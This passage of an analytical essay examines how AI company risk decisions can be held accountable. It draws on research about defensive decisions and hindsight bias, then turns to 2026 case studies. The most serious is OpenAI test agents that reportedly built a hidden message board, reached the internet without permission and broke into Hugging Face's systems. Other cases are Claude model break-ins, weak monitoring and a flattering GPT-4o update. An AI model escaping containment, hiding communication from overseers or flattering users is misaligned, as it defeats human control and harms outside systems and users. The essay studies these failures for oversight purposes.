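| Reason for following | Private estimate of the risk after the other decision | When people follow most |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Unchanged | Outsiders can see who stood alone |
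| Competition | Unchanged | The two products have the same customers |
| Honest learning | Moves towards the other view | The other side is well informed |
| Same news | Had already moved beforehand | Whether or not they know of the other decision |

For companies, it would help to compare releases with decisions to use a model internally. Few outsiders see the internal decisions, so reputation should affect them less. It would also help to know whether companies respond to releases by developers that don't compete with them. If they do, competition can't be the whole explanation. But the handful of leading companies each make only a few major decisions a year, so gathering enough cases could take a long time.

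Researchers could learn faster by studying reviewers inside the companies. A company could have two people review the same test report and separately randomize whether the second sees the first one's conclusion and whether managers will see the second reviewer's name. If second reviewers move towards the first only when managers can identify them, they are protecting their reputations. If they move just as far when anonymous, they are probably learning, and the company can check whether their estimates become more accurate.

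A company could start by counting how often its reviewers disagree. In the first example, honest assessors would disagree in 37.5% of cases, while a second assessor protecting her reputation would never disagree. Real reviewers may see clearer evidence and honestly agree much more often, so the company would need to compare its disagreement rate with the rate among pairs who work without seeing each other's conclusions.

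## Whether fear of penalties makes decisions safer or only easier to defend

Damage to a career is slow and uncertain. After a disaster, legislators usually want a more direct penalty, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a bonus. People who face these penalties look for ways to avoid blame, and the penalties make decisions safer if the easiest way is to prevent harm. If it is easier to order a pointless test or leave the decision to somebody else, people will do that instead, and their decisions will be easier to defend but no safer.

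### A drug that saves more people than it harms

In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, Tetlock and Boettger (1994) put participants in roughly the position of a drug regulator and asked them to judge whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The researchers varied the risk of side effects, the expected benefits, whether the drug was already on sale, and whether participants felt accountable for their judgment.

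Participants sensibly accepted the drug more readily when it was safer or did more good. But they were especially unwilling to accept a risk when they felt accountable and the drug was not yet on sale. When a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also more likely to postpone the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

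The same participants thought about the problem in more complex ways. Complex thinking looked like the main benefit of accountability in Tetlock's experiments on political opinions, but here it went together with procrastination, so a regulator can apparently weigh both sides carefully and still avoid deciding.

Tetlock and Boettger suggest that loss aversion and the wish to avoid blame reinforce each other when a change would harm identifiable people. They are reluctant to call the result a bias, because someone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one has a principled reason to refuse the change. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why people hesitated more when they had to answer for the decision, unless accountability made them take their principles more seriously.

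The result suggests that AI regulators would tolerate a risk in a model already on sale that they would not accept in a new one. Inside a company that releases a model every few months, launching may be the status quo. Someone who cancels a launch is then making a change that disappoints customers and colleagues, so accountability could push people towards release, though nobody seems to have tested this.

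### Doctors and lawsuits

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatments mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of physicians in specialties prone to lawsuits said they did so. But doctors may blame the threat of lawsuits for tests they would have ordered anyway, so it is better to look at what they do when that threat changes.

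*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) studied elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990, while some states were changing their liability laws. Reforms that directly limited what doctors might have to pay, such as caps on damages, cut medical spending by 5–9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications. According to NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice*, the savings were larger for patients with a milder form of heart disease than for heart attack patients. This makes sense because doctors have more discretion when intensive treatment isn't clearly necessary.

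States that limit liability may differ from other states in ways researchers can't see. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses a cleaner comparison from the American military. At the time, active-duty patients could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their dependents could, and so could anyone treated in a civilian hospital. When a base hospital closed, some active-duty patients had to go to civilian hospitals and gained the right to sue. Immunity from lawsuits reduced inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. In an interview, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers said much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests.

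Taken alone, these two studies suggest that fear of lawsuits leads to more tests and little else. But doctors often earn more by providing more care, some of which is dangerous. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine Revisited* points out that liability can offset this incentive, so it could either raise or lower overall spending.

Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in 2008 that caps on malpractice damages led to more procedures and more complications during labour. Another reform, which made it harder to shift a doctor's share of the damages onto a richer defendant such as a hospital, reduced both. Fear of lawsuits had apparently kept doctors from intervening unnecessarily.

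| Researchers | What reduced doctors' liability | Effect on treatment or spending | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler and McClellan | Direct limits on liability in the 1980s | 5–9% less spending | No substantial change |
| Frakes and Gruber | Immunity in military hospitals | 5% less inpatient spending | No measurable harm |
| Currie and MacLeod | Caps on damages | More procedures in childbirth | More complications |

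Later work has weakened the case that caps save money. In 2017, Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman re-examined the caps of the 1980s and found that spending did not fall after they were adopted. After nine states adopted caps between 2002 and 2005, Medicare spending on physicians' services rose by roughly 4%. Zenon Zabinski and Black also found that preventable harm in hospitals gradually rose in five states that adopted caps in those years. The military study is therefore the best evidence that defensive medicine exists, but it doesn't show that doctors in general would be just as careful without the threat of lawsuits.

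An AI company that feared lawsuits would probably run more tests too. A few percent of unnecessary testing would be worthwhile if it prevented a serious accident. It would be worse if the company chose tests that look thorough in court but are unlikely to find anything, because managers could mistake the clean results for evidence of safety.

### Second-best choices in a German administration

People also make defensive decisions when no lawsuit is likely. *C. Y. A* ("cover your ass"; Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. About 80% admitted to at least one such decision, and 17% to five or more.

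The true figures could be higher, because people may not like to admit this even in an anonymous survey. Senior managers also had to forward the invitation to those below them, and some may not have done so because they feared the answers.

Most of the examples managers gave involved other people. In 35% of them the manager wanted to avoid a conflict, and in 19% the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague despite expecting that person to damage the team. Sixteen months later, parts of the service had stalled and staff were looking for other jobs. Another hired a weaker internal candidate because superiors wanted it. Few managers thought legal consequences were an important reason for their decisions, so a promise not to sue or fine people would have prevented few of them. An AI safety reviewer with legal immunity may likewise still give in to a boss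 who wants to launch.

Managers reported fewer defensive decisions when their teams reacted to failure by looking for causes instead of someone to blame. This difference between teams accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions. Managers also described both their teams and the decisions in the same questionnaire, so someone unhappy at work may have described both negatively.

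A later experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers. Defensive decisions increased when managers lacked both the feeling that people could safely speak up or admit a mistake and a leader who behaved authentically. An authentic leader made up for the lack of safety. Managers may act differently in real life, however. The researchers also estimate that defensive decisions cost the organisation missed opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, but this is a first attempt with a new method.

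In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis also count it as defensive when officials fail to take a useful decision because they fear personal losses. Italy tried to reverse this incentive with an emergency decree in 2020. Officials who cost the state money by acting were liable only if they had done so intentionally, while those who cost it money by failing to act could still be liable for gross negligence. An AI law could make the same distinction for regulators, but this would also protect an official who carelessly approved a dangerous model.

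### Drug regulators and their deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the usual example of an overly cautious agency. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, on a website critical of the agency, argues that mistaken approvals, unlike mistaken rejections, tend to correct themselves because the victims become known.

In 1992, Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies to fund more reviewers. In return, the agency agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline, which was six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later reduced to ten, for others. If it missed this target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that this penalty would be quick and certain, whereas the damage to the agency's reputation from a bad approval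 would be slow and uncertain.

Carpenter and colleagues found that drug approvals began to bunch just before the deadlines, which had not happened before 1992. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving the FDA's most serious type of warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The researchers describe these figures as differences in probability, which overstates them somewhat. If 10% of the other drugs received the warning, 3.27 times the odds would mean that about 27% of the last-minute drugs did, not 33%. Safety withdrawals are rare, so the larger figure must rest on few cases.

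The FDA had already disputed a related 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and two other researchers, saying it could not reproduce their numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. An FDA official noted that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, which leaves few others for comparison. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later found errors in the 2012 data. After they corrected these and allowed for other differences between the drugs, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs, but it is not clear that they made the drugs less safe.

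Regulators also hurry without a formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Easier applications are unlikely to explain this pattern, because companies would have to submit them in time with local holidays. The researchers think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

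Drugs approved just before these breaks had more reported side effects, including deaths, than other drugs for the same type of disease. The difference was larger in Decembers that followed a slow year. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials in a hurry approve drugs because everyone can count approvals immediately, while side effects may take years to appear. They estimate that this causes roughly 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't account for patients who benefited from earlier access. If regulators are normally too strict, some haste could do more good than harm, but that would not justify relaxing the standard only in December.

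Whether drug regulators are too strict seems to depend on the disease. Drug trials in the United States usually have to limit an ineffective drug's chance of passing to 2.5%. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the limit that would minimise the total harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting useful ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, it was between 23.9% and 27.8%, so the usual standard was much too strict. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

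These results depend on how the researchers valued each kind of harm, and in practice the FDA is often more flexible about deadly diseases. The results also don't show that officials were afraid of blame. But a single standard is easy to defend, because nobody can accuse an official of favouritism for applying it. An AI regulator might like a single threshold for the same reason. However, if an unsafe model could cause a loss of 990, rather than the 90 in the earlier example, the right threshold would fall from 10% to 1%.

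### People who profit from danger

Penalties have a better record when the decision-maker would otherwise profit from taking too much risk. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, who could lose their own property if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, so bankers who married after the change had less to lose. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. The extra risk doesn't seem to have increased local investment.

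In a laboratory experiment by Qun Harris and colleagues for the Bank of England, participants took less risk when they could lose their bonus after a bad result. The effect weakened or disappeared when they also had to reach a performance target to earn the bonus. The threat of reclaiming an AI executive's bonus after an accident might therefore do little to reduce risk-taking if the bonus also depended on launching by a certain date.

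People may also switch to conduct the penalty doesn't cover. Many American companies have adopted clawback policies, which let them take back executives' pay if they later have to correct their accounts. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies had to correct their accounts less often after adopting these policies. But in a 2015 study, they found that managers also began to boost profits in ways that couldn't trigger a clawback, such as cutting research spending. If a law penalised only harm from released models, an AI company could similarly keep a risky model for internal use.

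Workplace inspections are a more encouraging case. California's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, and it could fine those that broke the rules. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than similar ones, with no detectable loss of jobs. The inspections may have mattered as much as the threat of a fine. An employer cited for a missing guard rail can comply only by fitting one, which also prevents accidents, but few AI safety rules are that concrete.

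### Opposite corrections for opposite biases

In that example, the executive felt harm and needless delay equally, while the official felt harm 99 times as heavily as delay, so neither used the right threshold of 10%. The table shows how two new penalties would change their thresholds. The penalties are measured on a scale where each person already feels a needless delay as a loss of 1.

| New penalty | Executive's threshold | Official's threshold |
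|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| 8 for releasing a model that does harm | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10 for needlessly holding back a safe model | 92% | 10% |

The penalty for harm makes the executive's decisions right but the official's slightly worse. The penalty for needless delay makes the official's decisions right, but it would lead the executive to release almost anything. A law that imposed the same penalty on everyone involved in a release would therefore improve some people's decisions and worsen others'.

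The penalty for delay is also hard to apply, because someone has to show that the delay was needless. The FDA's deadlines avoid this problem by penalising every late review, including those where more time would have revealed a danger.

The penalty for harm has a different weakness. If investigators can trace harm to a particular decision only one time in four, the penalty must be 32 to deter an executive as much as a certain penalty of 8. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, the right threshold might be 1%, which would require a penalty of 98 if it were certain and 392 if it followed one time in four. No executive can lose that much, so even complete ruin may not make one careful enough about the worst risks. This is an argument for checks before release.

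### Which way AI decision-makers lean

Nobody seems to have measured whether people at AI companies lean toward risk or caution. Executives who hold valuable shares and face impatient investors probably resemble the executive in the example, and the evidence from bankers suggests that personal liability would make them more careful. But an AI company also has reasons to fear a public accident, and Anthropic's decision in November to delay training shows that a company can hold back without a legal penalty.

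People inside one company may also err in different directions. A junior reviewer who will take the blame for a missed danger is more like the official, and extra penalties could lead them to object to every model. Managers might then learn to ignore the objections. Penalties like those of Britain's Senior Managers Regime avoid some of this problem because they apply only to senior people.

The size of the effects is also hard to predict. We can infer little from a 5% change in hospital spending about how a lawsuit would affect a company that may release only a few important models a year. Doctors see colleagues being sued and learn what courts expect, but no court seems to have held an AI executive personally liable for a release. Until some courts have ruled, executives will have to guess what counts as a reasonable decision. Some may do too much to protect themselves, while others may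 ignore the threat.

A company could find out more by asking its own staff the question that Artinger and colleagues put to German managers. After each major release decision, everyone involved would say anonymously whether they had supported the option they thought best. Those who had not would say whether the option they supported was bolder or more cautious than the one they preferred, and whose reaction they were worried about. The company should collect the answers for senior and junior staff separately, because an average could hide overly bold executives and overly cautious reviewers.

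## Whether an AI risk decision can be judged at all

An anonymous survey could show whether people supported the option they thought best, but not whether they had good reason to think so. All five views on accountability depend on somebody being able to tell a good decision from a lucky one. The results of an AI release alone rarely show the difference, and written records help with only some decisions.

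### Twenty releases without a catastrophe

Suppose two companies have each released 20 models without a catastrophe. One took a 0.1% risk with each release, and the other took a 1% risk. The first company had a 98% chance of a clean record (0.999^20), and the second had an 82% chance (0.99^20).

| Risk of catastrophe per release | Chance of 20 releases without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 82% |
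| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

If a director initially thinks a company is equally likely to be taking a 0.1% or a 1% risk with each release, 20 clean releases should make the director only about 55% sure that the risk is the lower one. Reaching 95% would take about 325 clean releases, and any company's models will have changed beyond recognition before it makes that many.

A record of 20 safe releases is evidence against very high risks, since a company that took a 10% risk each time would probably have had a catastrophe by now. But the record barely distinguishes a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, and if a catastrophe would be bad enough, that difference decides whether a release is reasonable. These inferences also depend on the risk staying the same. If each model is more capable than the last, 20 safe releases may be poor evidence about the next one.

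### How the risk looks afterwards

A catastrophe would be much more informative, but hindsight bias would make it seem more predictable to reviewers than it was, and outcome bias would then make the decision look worse.

In Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the result, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it.

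That shift multiplies the estimated odds of a British victory by about 2.6. If hindsight had the same effect on a 5% risk, reviewers would remember it as 12%. That is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, so a correct decision to release would look like a mistake.

Hindsight bias also affects judgments of negligence. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those asked to decide before any flood, 24% thought the risk justified the cost. Of those who learned that a flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent for not paying. A judge's warning about hindsight made little difference.

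Investigators start from an accident and work backwards, so they find the warnings that came before it but have no reason to look for similar warnings that were not followed by an accident.

### Anthropic's "low" rating

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from models acting against its intentions as "low" as of July 15. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had rated a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025. No catastrophe has happened, which is the likely outcome under either rating.

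Anthropic supported the new rating with eight main claims. Among them were that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The company also listed ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the rating. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods behind the rating would detect a higher risk.

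A "low" risk rating is weak evidence if the assessment would often give the same rating when the risk is high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessment comes out as "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is a 16% chance after seeing a "low" rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight, and they had no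 other access to the company.

More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

Whether Anthropic made a good decision in August depends on the kind of accountability applied. A process reviewer would have criticised the argument, as METR did, even though the conclusion was probably right. METR (2026) had reached a similar view in May of Anthropic's earlier rating of the risk from automated research. The company had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence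 of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

The "low" rating could not have been scored for accuracy, because it has no number or date attached. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify, and that it is too early to talk of auditing them. This is true of the overall rating, but some narrower questions beneath it can be checked. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Its staff could have forecast whether they would find a fourth by the end of September, which they did.

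METR agreed that the risk was low, so an outside reviewer with the power to stop Anthropic would presumably have let it continue. But if the main reason for agreeing is that the models can't yet do enough harm, the approval shouldn't carry over to a more capable model.

### Two months at OpenAI

In the case of OpenAI's agents, by contrast, something did go wrong. The agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report also describes what its staff saw beforehand. The dates below come from *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

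| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board; they decided not to stop the test |
| July 8–13 | The agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
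| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

California's complaint gives a simpler account, in which OpenAI learned from Hugging Face what had happened. In both accounts, nearly two months passed after the first signs before anyone at OpenAI understood them.

OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. That is a fair admission, but it doesn't settle whether the staff on duty on June 27 decided badly given what they knew. Stopping a test does little harm and is easy to reverse. If a break-in at another company is 50 times as bad as stopping a test, staff should stop the test whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds about 2%. The staff already knew that agents were using an unauthorised channel to move through the network, so it is hard to see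 how they could have been 98% sure that nothing worse would follow.

The best defence of the staff is that monitoring tools raise many false alarms. If the tool had raised hundreds of similar alerts that month and all the others were harmless, stopping for each one could have done more harm than good. A reviewer would need to know how many such alerts there were and how many were harmless. A critic who looks only at the June 27 alert will probably be too harsh.

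A process review in late June should have asked who had the authority to stop the test, what would have required them to stop it, and whether they knew about the sightings in May. Poor answers would have shown a fault in the process whether or not an attack followed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the message board was wiped and the agents rebuilt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the agents did this within days of evaluations restarting. The board's return was a stronger warning than its first appearance because it made an isolated accident a much less likely explanation.

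A forecast could also have helped. Having to estimate the chance that agents would reach an outside system within a month would have given the staff a reason to look up how often agents had got out before. The outcome would have been clear by mid-July, although one bad forecast would have proved little about anyone's judgment.

Neither outside review covered May and June, when people made the important decisions. METR's pilot study, which included OpenAI, covered February 16 to March 16. After the attack, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, and they produced 91 pages on what the agents did that week. An investigation meant to hold people accountable would have to start earlier.

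Accountability might also have to start with executives. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the releases on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed.

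The emails are unusually good evidence because people wrote them before the attack, so hindsight can't have changed them. The people who wrote them also identified the right weakness. The executives answered the warning with a deadline but gave no reason to think the monitoring was adequate, and a process reviewer could have objected to that reply on the day they sent it.

People also disagree about what kind of failure this was. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, published its first brief, on this incident. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, but treats the agents' own goals as the graver concern. The panel warned that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can control more capable ones.

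Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the UN's AI panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because the panel did mention the neglected cybersecurity, but it is a useful warning for anyone assigning responsibility. Even if training gave the agents goals that nobody wanted, people still chose how closely to watch them and whether to stop the test.

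### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that caused it to flatter users. Its replies endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans and encouraged their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explained its decision to launch the update in a post on May 2, 2025. The update had done well in standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched. The company now says this was the wrong decision and it should have paid more attention to the testers.

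An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the launch procedure would probably have approved the release. A reviewer who required a written answer to each objection would have asked what the testers meant by "off", and somebody might then have tested for flattery. OpenAI has since said that it will let testers' impressions block a launch even when the measured results are good.

The trial accurately showed that people liked the update, but that was the wrong thing to measure, because people do like flattery, at least at first. Asking a forecaster whether OpenAI would have to withdraw the update within a month would have been more useful. Outside reviewers would probably not have helped, because they concentrated on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, and few people then considered a model's personality a reason to stop a release.

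The testers' doubts look more convincing now than they could have at the time. Suppose they had raised doubts about 10 of the previous 20 updates, and only one of those 10 had caused trouble. Launching would then have been easier to defend than if they had raised doubts about only two, one of which had caused trouble. OpenAI hasn't published such figures, although it could presumably work them out from its records.

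### Near misses and how long they stay hidden

Near misses can reveal differences in risk between companies that have had no catastrophes. Suppose near misses are 20 times as common as catastrophes. A company with a 1% risk of catastrophe per release then has a 20% chance of a near miss each time, and a company with a 0.1% risk has a 2% chance. After 20 releases, the riskier company has about a 1% chance of having had no near misses, compared with 67% for the safer one.

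Comparing two companies by their near misses works only if the ratio of near misses to disasters is similar at both. A company with good last-minute safeguards might have many near misses and few disasters. Somebody also has to find the near misses, and Anthropic went looking for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company's first search found three incidents. Staff found a fourth, which the search tool had missed, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer. Preparing for the review exposed this incident before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

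That fourth incident dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In February, Anthropic rated its main risks without knowing about the incident. It would be unfair to blame the raters for ignoring evidence they didn't have, but a reviewer could fairly ask why nobody had looked for it.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, notes that Anthropic failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its filters for chemical and biological dangers. The company then raised its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. People could see that the earlier rating had rested on a false assumption without waiting for an attack.

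The time a company takes to notice a problem is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on whether the problem ended in disaster.

| Problem | Time before the company recognised it |
|---|---|
| Flattery by GPT-4o | About 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents getting out | Nearly 2 months after the first signs |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | About 7 months |
| Gap in Anthropic's filters | 11 months |

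These figures don't show which company is more careful, because millions of people could see the flattery, whereas the January incident was buried in old transcripts. A fairer comparison would be to plant similar problems at several companies and time how long each takes to find them. Reversed decisions need to be interpreted just as cautiously, since a reversal shows that somebody noticed an error, and a company that never reverses anything may not be looking for errors.

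Even then, one company's near misses may be too few to learn from. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Companies would have to pool their incidents and define near misses the same way before anyone could compare their records.

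### How outsiders grade the procedures

Outsiders who can't judge individual decisions can still grade the procedures that companies say they follow. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve safety frameworks and gave Anthropic the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company could raise its score to 54% by adopting the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion.

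The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best peer on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. This makes every later review harder, because a reviewer can't say that a decision exceeded a limit the company never set. Most companies also scored close to zero on promising to look for unknown dangers. The flattering update is a small example of what a company can miss when it tests only for problems it has already listed.

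The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, also ranked Anthropic first in its July 2025 index, with a C+. It gave no company more than a D for its plans to control AI at human level or beyond. The agreement between the two rankings is mildly reassuring, but both depend heavily on what companies publish, and Anthropic overlooked a break-in for seven months despite ranking first.

Researchers could test the grades by checking whether companies with better scores find their problems sooner. But with only twelve companies, the correlation would have to be about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. A more basic difficulty, according to Ziosi and colleagues, is that the science of AI risk has no stable consensus for graders to use as a standard.

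Reviewers often disagree even in fields with an established science. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, trained doctors read the files of 111 patients who had died in hospital and judged whether better care could have saved them. The reliability of two doctors' combined ratings was 0.34, meaning that only about a third of the variation reflected real differences between the cases. A hospital would need about 16 doctors per file to raise that to 0.8, by the usual formula for combining raters.

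An AI company could run the same check by giving several reviewers the same decision records without telling them how the decisions turned out. If the reviewers agreed no better than those doctors did, the verdict of one or two of them would be too unreliable to justify dismissing anyone. They might still agree on the clearest failures, such as a written warning that nobody answered.
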